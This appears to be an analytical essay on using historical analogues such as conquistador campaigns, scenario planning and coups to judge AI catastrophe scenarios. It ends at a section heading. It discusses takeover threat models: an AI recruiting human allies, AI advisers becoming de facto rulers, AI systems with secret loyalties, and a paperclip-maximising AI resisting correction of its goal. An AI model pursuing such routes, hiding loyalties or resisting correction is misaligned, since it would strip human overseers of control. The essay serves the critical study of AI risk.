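# Using historical cases and analogues to ground AI catastrophe scenarios

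## What it means to ground a catastrophe scenario

An AI catastrophe scenario sets out step by step how artificial intelligence could bring disaster on a whole society or the human species. Some writers describe a takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control that nobody else can reverse. Others describe economies or power networks that fail and never recover, or a nuclear war that begins with a machine's mistake. Because nothing of the kind has happened, these writers often reason from analogues, which are past or present cases that they believe work in the same way. Examples include the Spanish conquests in the Americas, military coups, stock market crashes, blackouts and false alarms of nuclear attack. Grounding a scenario means basing its steps on such cases rather than on invention alone.

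A scenario describes one way the future could go, and its writer need not expect it to happen. A forecaster states how likely an event is, and later events can count for or against that statement. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of past events to which the future event seems to belong, and work out a base rate, the share of those events that ended in the outcome of interest. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have very little to work from. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk strategy, observes that nobody can compare how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI with how often it has failed to.

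Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) met a similar obstacle in the academic literature. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss) and concluded that the futures these papers describe can be neither proved nor disproved. Readers can only judge how plausible those futures are, and Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. They are critics of this literature and would prefer more attention to how existing AI is embedded in society, but someone who takes the risk seriously has just as much reason to ask what makes a scenario plausible.

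### A thought experiment without a case

Perhaps the best-known scenario of AI catastrophe has no analogue. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly gave it the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The machine resists every attempt to correct its goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom argued that it would resist because an agent that ranks its options by how many paperclips they yield will rank acquiring another goal very low, since an agent with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

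Bostrom (2012) later generalized this reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

Bostrom devised the paperclip maximiser to make readers defend the assumption that a very clever machine would see that paperclips are pointless, and it succeeds. But its force comes entirely from premises about goals and power. Bostrom does not describe how the machine gets its first factory, who notices, or how they respond. He supposes that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to thwart them, so a reader who doubts this has no event to examine.

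Past blackouts can ground a scenario in which AI systems run a continent's electricity supply. In the scenario, one system disconnects an overloaded line, the load moves to neighbouring lines, and these disconnect too. Large blackouts have spread this way, so an engineer can look up how far they spread and what stopped them, and then ask whether AI control would make the spread wider or narrower. The scenario may still be wrong, but critics can now dispute specific claims in it.

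Bostrom himself gave a reason to distrust this kind of comparison. In the 2003 paper he warned against using earlier technologies to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human or animal ones. He argued that such minds might copy themselves at almost no cost and might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days. This warning seems to apply most to analogues whose mechanism, the chain of causes that produced the outcome, depends on human motives such as greed, loyalty or fear of punishment. It applies less to a blackout, where the causes are load and capacity. It also applies to reassuring comparisons, because if AI is too unlike everything before it for us to learn from past disasters, we can't take comfort from past recoveries.

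### Fiction as a false precedent

People who lack a real case often use a fictional one. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, listeners responded with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought the films distorted their judgement even though none of them believed the films were true.

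Novelists and screenwriters have to hold an audience, and what does so is a poor guide to what is likely. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from Bostrom, notes that hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning or a fight, though that could be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot soldiers. Fiction writers also can't say that the hero carried a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. They have to choose one version of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Readers then give all these guesses a short label, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", as though they were one idea.

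Yudkowsky used bits of evidence to explain the problem with starting from a fictional scenario. Each bit halves the number of possibilities still open. He likened the plot of *The Matrix* to a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, and held that nearly all the work is in gathering the first 98 bits, the evidence that would make this particular future worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that work and is treating the film, in Yudkowsky's phrase, as "an illustrative historical case", as if its events had happened on another planet much like Earth.

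A real case avoids the most obvious of these objections, because it happened, but it may not avoid the others. Historians also describe the past as a single sequence of events, and people remember the dramatic conquests and crashes. A writer who replaces the Terminator with Hernán Cortés, the leader of the Spanish conquest of Mexico, now has a real event but may still ask only whether history will repeat itself.

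### Plausible and probable

Planners had to think about unprecedented events long before anyone wrote about AI takeovers. Herman Kahn, an American strategist who studied nuclear war, made the scenario a tool of military planning. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, defines a scenario as a fairly detailed account of a sequence of imagined events that "could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn saw no use for probabilities in such work. When the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the early 1970s, its planner Pierre Wack changed what the word meant. Kahn's scenario was a path from the present to a future event, whereas Wack compared several alternative future states.

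In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) sought to replace forecasts, which he thought were most likely to fail when a company needed them most, when the world stopped behaving as before. His team at Shell looked for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already occurred but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, an observer can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. In the oil market, the team noticed that no exporting country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend the revenue usefully, so the countries able to pump much more oil would have little reason to. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's managers a family of scenarios in which supply broke down around 1975, and the disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

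The episode is fair evidence in favour of scenarios that rest on a mechanism, although Wack was reporting on his own work. He acknowledged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning.

Harvard Business Review (2013) described Shell-style planning as having "never really been about predicting the future". Shell's planners avoided assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, since doing so requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list developments they haven't imagined. Yet Wack still judged likelihood, calling one family of scenarios the most likely outcome and another clearly implausible. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced how the choice between the two terms had divided the field into schools, and argued for combining them.

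Calling an AI scenario "plausible" can mean that it deserves investigation or that it is fairly probable. The distinction matters to readers because a scenario can deserve investigation even when there are no grounds for calling it fairly probable.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument from a historical case to a future one is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what makes such arguments good or bad. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. On this view, a comparison between soldiers and software can work even if the two do not resemble each other, but one thing must lead to another in the same way in both cases.

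An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar case, the target, from a familiar one, the source. The two share certain features and the source has a further one, so the target plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might bear life, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out arguments like Reid's in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations link similar items across the columns, such as the Earth's orbit and that of Mars. Vertical relations connect items within a column, such as a cause and its effect. Reid had plenty of horizontal relations but no account of how turning on an axis helps to produce life.

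Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she ruled out analogies in which the target was known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. When they learned that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Paul Bartha later proposed a more flexible test with two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature (he calls this prior association), and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target (potential for generalisation).

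These conditions are better than counting similarities and differences, because a similarity may be irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" between line segments, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

Hesse's causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and guessed that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his guess was still a good one. However, Franklin ended his note by calling for an experiment to test it. Nobody can safely run the full experiment on an AI takeover, so a scenario writer has to rely much more on the causal account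 than Franklin did.

This leads to three questions about any historical case. First, did the mechanism produce the outcome in the original case, or did something else, such as disease, luck or a rival's mistake? Second, do the conditions the mechanism depended on also hold for AI? This is the question of transfer, whether what worked in the original case would also work for AI. Third, does the mechanism lead all the way to the endpoint, the final state the writer claims, such as human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control?

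Hesse and Bartha cover the first two questions. Catastrophe scenarios need the third because their conclusions are usually larger than anything in the source. Markets recover from crashes, for example, and conquered peoples have descendants. Convergence Analysis argues that neither a massive cyber attack nor an accidental "flash crash" would directly threaten humanity's future, and treats finding threats that are both plausible and truly existential as an open problem. Lesser disasters could still matter indirectly, by weakening a society's ability to respond or by serving as a warning. Some writers hold that they could also accumulate until recovery becomes impossible, but this is a further claim that the original case does not establish.

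### What an analogue can supply

How much evidence an analogue must provide depends on what the writer uses it for. The least demanding use is to bring to mind a possibility that the reader would have overlooked. Even a poor analogue can do this, though Yudkowsky complained that a vivid example may just as easily crowd out other possibilities.

A case can also serve as an existence proof, a single real event showing that something supposedly impossible has happened. If a sceptic claims that a few hundred people can never bring down a state of millions, one instance refutes the claim, however rare such instances are. But it refutes only that claim, and the sceptic can still argue that software could not do what soldiers did in that case.

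More often, a writer takes a mechanism from the case, and then the first two questions apply in full. The most ambitious use of a case is to help estimate a base rate. For that, the writer may not need to understand the mechanism, just as an insurer can price a risk without a theory of its causes. But the writer does need a complete reference class, including the failures, and a reason to put AI in it.

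Writers go wrong when they shift from one use of a historical case to another. For example, a writer might use one conquest to show that a small force can defeat a large society, and later treat such victories as the normal result.

Selecting on the outcome, which means studying only cases where the outcome occurred, makes it easy to mistake an existence proof for a base rate or a mechanism. To take an invented example, suppose a writer studies ten successful coups and finds that the plotters seized the national broadcaster in every one. This suggests that seizing the broadcaster helps a coup succeed. But suppose there were also forty failed coups in the same period, and the plotters seized the broadcaster in all of those too. The success rate is then 20%, and control of the broadcaster doesn't distinguish the coups that succeeded from those that failed. The ten successes still serve as an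 existence proof, since one is enough to show that a coup can succeed. They can't provide a base rate, however, and they leave the mechanism in doubt, because the writer can't tell which of the conditions present at each success made a difference.

### Why detail persuades

A grounded scenario tends to be a detailed one, and detail has a cost that readers rarely notice. The conjunction rule of probability states that two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

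P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Each step that a writer adds to a scenario either lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. With ten such steps, it falls to about 11%.

Wack's team at Shell used this arithmetic to challenge their own managers' optimism. They named a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful "three miracles" because of the unlikely things it required. The first was that every oil province would yield the necessary reserves. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so, but saw only a very small chance that all of them would. If there were just three provinces and their results were independent, the chance would be under 3%.

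People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended in the same year. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for invasion and suspension, against 0.14% for suspension alone. A question about oil gave a smaller gap in the same direction: 0.36% for a dramatic price rise together with a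 30% fall in American consumption, and 0.22% for the fall alone.

No participant saw both versions of a question, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any one person's answers. A more charitable reading is that the invasion reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had failed to consider. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario partly corrected a failure of imagination. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but thought they could be highly misleading as a main tool for judging probability. Besides the conjunction error, they argued that scenarios are biased towards plans that succeed through a series of likely steps, and against the many separate, individually unlikely ways a plan could fail. This bias may be a more serious problem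 than the conjunction error for takeover scenarios, which nearly always follow a plan that works.

People make this error less often when they consider each part separately. In another of their studies, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men of any age who had suffered one. When the question asked instead for numbers out of 100 men, the share making the mistake fell to 25%, and to 11% when students also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A scenario writer can do the same by giving a separate estimate for each step, which also lets critics dispute particular steps.

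The conjunction rule applies to a scenario exactly as told, so it is a weaker objection when the writer offers the scenario as one of several similar paths to the same endpoint. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that follows AI development month by month, can be read this way. If the paths exclude one another, their probabilities add up, so twenty paths with a 1% chance each give the endpoint a 20% chance, although any one of them will almost certainly prove false. The writer then has to say what the paths have in common. Otherwise any detail that proves wrong can be dismissed as incidental, and no evidence could count against the scenario. The common features also limit the total probability. If all twenty paths begin with an AI system escaping its developers' control, and the chance of that is 10%, then the paths together cannot have a chance above 10%, and at least some of the 1% estimates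 were too high.

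## The conquistadors: can a small force take over a much larger society?

An AI system that tried to take over the world would probably begin with a place on some laboratory's computers, hardly any money and no soldiers. Some people who study AI risk have concluded that it would therefore need almost magical abilities. They argue that a single actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, so it must either start out as something like a great power or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

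Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts and later a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to refute this claim with history. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three campaigns by conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese soldier-explorers of the early sixteenth century. He warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, though he thought these cases suggestive.

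### Three campaigns

In the spring of 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, by Kokotajlo's count. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and more than 200,000 people lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

On his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and in the usual account Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. But the people of Tenochtitlan were turning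 against the Spaniards. In the summer of 1520, after Moctezuma's death, the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Aztecs.

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards therefore made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attacking army, which may have been as large as the defending one.

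Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had already killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's surviving sons had gone to war over the throne. Atahualpa, who had just won, agreed to meet Pizarro. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he had some forty thousand men nearby and felt he had little to fear. Pizarro's men ambushed his retinue and seized him. The Inca army held back, perhaps from confusion or for fear of getting him killed.

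Pizarro collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took Cuzco, the Inca capital, the same year with the help of local allies. He then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and raised a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. They did not control the whole region until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

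The third campaign aimed to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, so that the Portuguese could shut everyone else out of the richest trade in the world. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan it in 1506, only eight years after the Portuguese first sailed into that ocean. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro received, and local allies were crucial to his success too. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks that Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better, though not dramatically so. He dates the completion of the plan to 1513.

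### How a few hundred men gathered an army

Kokotajlo's explanation of these campaigns starts with a modest technical advantage. Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but they did not make the Spaniards invincible. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly wiped out several times. Kokotajlo also imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did.

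He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquistadors had gained from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The conquistadors therefore had a good sense of which promises they could break and which outrages local people would tolerate. The rulers they met had never dealt with such visitors and misjudged them. Atahualpa's side, for example, seems not to have expected a kidnapping.

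This kind of skill won the conquistadors allies, who helped them win battles. In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror offers a better Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. He doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once. He beats one, recruits from the losers and from onlookers who now want to be on the winning side, and takes a larger force into the next battle.

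Suppose, for illustration, that each victory multiplies a force by a factor *r*, so that after *n* victories a force of size *F* has grown to *F* × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *r* is 2, then 500 men become 64,000 after seven victories. If *r* is 0.9, because the force loses more men in each battle than it attracts, fewer than 250 remain. The outcome depends mostly on whether *r* is above or below 1, and a modest advantage may be enough to lift it above 1. A reader of the talk made a similar point by comparing conquest to an epidemic, arguing that once the advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage is.

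Another reader objected that if every conquest made the next one easier, as in this model, somebody should have conquered the whole world by now. Kokotajlo replied that empires become harder to run as they grow, because messages travel further, languages multiply and the ruling group becomes less cohesive. A third reader estimated that large premodern empires seldom exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation. So *r* seems to fall as the territory grows. This matters for AI takeover because the endpoint is control of the whole world, and none of the three conquerors came close to that.

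### What Kokotajlo infers about AI

Kokotajlo reasons that if a small advantage was enough for Cortés, an AI would not need self-replicating nanobots or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Better software for flying drones, intercepting missiles, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda might be enough. He also imagines a war between two groups of humans in which the group advised by AI systems wins. By the end, the AI advisers have become the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. In the talk, he said that a realistic AI takeover would mostly not be military.

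He draws two further lessons. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, so an AI that learns quickly might be dangerous even if it starts out knowing little about the world. And the conquistadors were fighting one another while they conquered, so competition among AI systems might not protect humans. The second lesson looks weaker to me than the first would to a critic

 of the whole comparison. The conquistadors shared a language, a religion and a king, and most of them stood to gain from Spanish rule whoever led it. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well too, but the conquests give no evidence about whether rival AI systems would have comparable interests in common.

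Cortés relied on divisions among his opponents, and similar divisions exist today. States and companies compete, and one that is losing might accept help from an AI it does not fully trust, as the Aztecs' enemies accepted help from Cortés. But developers can test AI systems, though imperfectly, whereas nobody in Mexico could test a copy of Cortés before dealing with him. An AI also depends at first on chips and electricity that humans control. However, an AI could copy itself, which Cortés could not do. James Miller, who reused the story in *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, acknowledged that his comparison assumes several competing AIs, none of which quickly overwhelms the rest.

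### The dispute over smallpox

Kokotajlo's account gave disease a minor part. Matthew Barnett, one of two critics he credits by name, argued that European diseases were the main cause of the American conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles, and Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer many African states until the late nineteenth century, even though those states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria. If Barnett is right, the conquests are a reason to worry about AI-designed pandemics but little evidence of what a small, clever force can do.

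Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Barnett answered that Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Barnett's objection is fair, because Albuquerque attempted less than the other conquerors, and his is the only case in which disease didn't help.

The other reply was about how much disease weakened the defenders. Kokotajlo put the original imbalance at about 10,000 to one. If disease destroyed 90% of the defenders' strength, the imbalance was still 1,000 to one, and the victory still needs explaining. Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong. He argued that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and many of the survivors are sick or disabled. Another reader suggested that on Barnett's view the loss of power was 99.9%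 or more, and Barnett accepted this as a fairly good summary. The imbalance would then be at most ten to one, and overcoming it would be much less remarkable.

Neither man had a measure of how power declines with population. Kokotajlo suspected that the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to half the population, comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He predicted that historians would find few cases of small bands of outsiders seizing European states after that plague, but he had not checked. He did qualify his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least."

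Kokotajlo later withdrew it, after reading what he called "three giant history books". His reasons were probably similar to those he gave in comments on another posting of the essay, where he discussed Charles Mann's *1493*. He admitted that Mann disagreed with him about disease, but thought Mann exaggerated. Smallpox spread through the capital only after the Spaniards had fled it. It also killed Cortés's indigenous allies, and the remaining defenders still put up an intense fight.

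The timing does support Kokotajlo on one point. Cortés won his most important ally in 1519, before the epidemic, so disease cannot explain why that alliance began. It may still explain much of what followed. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. In Peru the epidemic came first and set off the succession dispute, so Barnett's explanation fits better there. However, an essay on History News Network warns against using germs to explain all of colonial history, since this can push the colonists' violence into the background.

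Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop the caveat. Even if disease mattered less than Barnett thought, all three conquerors arrived among people already in conflict with one another. Historians of Mexico now treat that conflict as central to the conquest.

### Whose war was it?

Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades before Cortés came. Its warriors and their Otomi allies fought him in September 1519 before the Tlaxcalans decided to join him. According to the archaeologist David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (2021), they contributed tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the country and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Without that refuge, the flight from Tenochtitlan in 1520 might well have ended the expedition.

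Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) rejects the idea that a few Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly summarized his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall does not deny that the Spaniards had advantages. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he attributes the outcome to a combination of five factors and puts epidemic disease first, which is a difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument. He also thinks the long steel sword mattered more than guns or horses, although *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, finds his case against the superiority of Spanish weapons less convincing.

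Restall's view is no longer unusual. Dyck (2024) reviewed eight books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and described the old question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires as misleading. Kokotajlo started from nearly the same question. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and Central America where the Aztecs lived.

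Restall went further in a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, which Cañizares-Esguerra summarizes in a review. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and started a massacre on the way at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. He thinks Moctezuma was never a prisoner and had drawn the 250 surviving Spaniards into his palaces to add them to his collection of curiosities. On his account, noble factions from several cities fought one another in the final siege, and the Spanish captains did not control the campaign.

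The collection theory is a bold reading of Moctezuma's motives, but the story that Cortés ruled through a captive emperor goes back to Cortés's own letters to the king of Spain, and he had strong reasons to make himself look in command. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* points out that Spaniards who petitioned the crown for rewards deliberately understated the number of indigenous soldiers. The Tlaxcalans also petitioned, and claimed to have rescued Cortés during the siege. Carballo notes that one of their illustrated histories shows them welcoming Cortés with gifts of food and leaves out the battles. An Otomi map of the same events shows Spanish horsemen beheading people. Given these sources, historians can be confident that indigenous forces made up nearly all of the army, but much less confident about who directed it.

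So the Spaniards joined a war that others had their own reasons to fight. Yet they ended up ruling the winners as well as the losers, and any account that gives the Tlaxcalans the leading role has to explain this. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels and took control instead, and he admits that diplomatic cunning is only part of the answer. Carballo adds that powerful states in the region usually took tribute from defeated cities and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect a new balance of power of the same kind, but Spain was building an empire that governed its subjects directly. The Tlaxcalans did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. Kokotajlo also suggested that disease may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies after the victory, even if it did little to win the war.

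This history weakens the case that a tiny force can overpower a large society and strengthens Kokotajlo's other scenario, in which AIs advise a human faction. The Tlaxcalans reasonably accepted help against an old enemy, but they misjudged what their partner would become once that enemy was gone. A government or company that relied on AI to defeat a rival could make the same mistake. An AI taking this route could start out weaker, but it would need people with armies or money to want its help.

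### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered whether he had cherry-picked his cases and concluded that he had not. He wrote that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also wrote that when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he guessed that there would be a similar conqueror from around the same time, searched, and found Albuquerque. But a search for conquerors leaves out those who failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

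In 1513, the year in which Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed his plan, Albuquerque failed to take Aden, the fortified port near the entrance to the Red Sea. He attacked with well over a thousand men, but their scaling ladders broke under the soldiers' weight, stranding the men already on the walls, and he withdrew. Aden mattered because merchants could still carry spices to Egypt through the Red Sea as long as the Portuguese did not control its entrance. With the same technology and experience, Albuquerque took some ports and not others, and his plan to close the ocean to rivals remained incomplete.

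The Portuguese did no better against Ming China. In 1521 a Chinese fleet drove their ships from Tunmen, on the coast near present-day Hong Kong, and it beat a second Portuguese fleet the following year. The Portuguese had come for trade and a foothold, not to conquer China, but their defeats show how they fared against a large state that could concentrate its forces and had no rebellious province offering them an army. A technical lead of this size also gives an attacker only a limited time, because defenders can copy or capture the technology. Chinese officials later copied Portuguese cannon. Citing R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest, Dyck reports that the Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

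Pánfilo de Narváez is an especially useful comparison with Cortés, who defeated him in 1520 even though Narváez commanded a larger Spanish force with similar weapons. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida with about 400 men and marched most of them inland. He found no rich empire, no emperor to seize and no local coalition to join. Hunger, disease, attacks and shipwreck destroyed the expedition, and only four of the men who had gone inland reached Mexico, eight years later.

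Pedro de Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains, so he had as much relevant experience as anyone alive. In 1534 he sailed from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. His men plundered the people they met, and many of the indigenous people he had forced to come died in the Andean snow. By the time he arrived, Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had already founded a Spanish settlement at Quito. Alvarado negotiated and went home. A rival Spanish captain in the same region had thousands of Cañari warriors on his side. Alvarado's failure therefore fits the view that alliances mattered more than equipment, though bad weather and a late arrival would explain it almost as well.

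The success rate in these cases depends on what counts as an attempt. If Kokotajlo's three conquerors are the successes and his six to twelve lost parties are the failures, the rate is between 20% and 33%. He could exclude the parties that never found an empire, since they had none to conquer. Someone else could count each port that Albuquerque attacked as a separate attempt, or add the many raids that left no record. Each choice is defensible and gives a different rate, but none of these rates is an estimate of how often a small AI would succeed.

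### Japan and the value of warning

Kokotajlo later suggested Japan as a contrasting case. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. Kokotajlo thought the Americans' technological advantage was at least as large as the conquistadors', yet Japan kept its independence and modernised its army and economy. He attributed this to the Japanese matching the Americans in diplomatic and strategic skill. Japanese officials knew, for instance, that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier, so they understood the foreign threat much better than Atahualpa had.

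The case supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience, but it does not separate experience from other factors. Perry wanted trade and harbours, and the United States was not trying to annex Japan. The Japanese political order also did not survive intact, although Kokotajlo implied that it did when he wrote that there was no regime change. The government signed unequal treaties with Western powers, and domestic opponents overthrew it in 1868, partly because of foreign pressure.

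Still, Japan's example suggests that a weaker society can benefit from a warning. People will probably have dealt with many AI systems before one could attempt a takeover, and they may have seen smaller incidents of deception or loss of control. That would put them in a better position than the Aztecs or Incas, as long as the earlier systems behave enough like the later ones for the experience to be useful.

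### The claim the conquests refute

The three campaigns refute the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone it will eventually rule, since Cortés and Pizarro did not. But by the time Cortés took Tenochtitlan, he was part of a coalition about as strong as its enemy, so a defender of the claim can still say that a conqueror must assemble superior power, even if most of it belongs to other people. The argument about AI takeover then depends on whether an AI could attract that kind of support and keep control of it afterwards. The conquests make this worth investigating, but they don't show how often small forces win.

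## Coups: what stops a small group from seizing a state

Cortés depended on allies who already had armies, whereas people who stage a coup need the state's own soldiers and officials to obey them or at least stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what has limited coups until now and whether advanced AI would remove that limit. The report, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is mostly about the risk that heads of state, military officials or executives of leading AI companies might use AI to take power, rather than about AI systems rebelling.

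Coups come in two main kinds. In a military coup, officers abruptly and illegally remove the government. In a self-coup, also called an executive coup, a sitting leader gets rid of the courts, legislature or elections that constrain him. A self-coup can happen overnight or over many years. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of a slow self-coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian.

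Forethought argues that the need for obedience limits both kinds. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

The report describes three ways AI much more capable than 2025 systems could weaken this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until they held positions of power and then served someone else. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

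### Why officers back the likely winner

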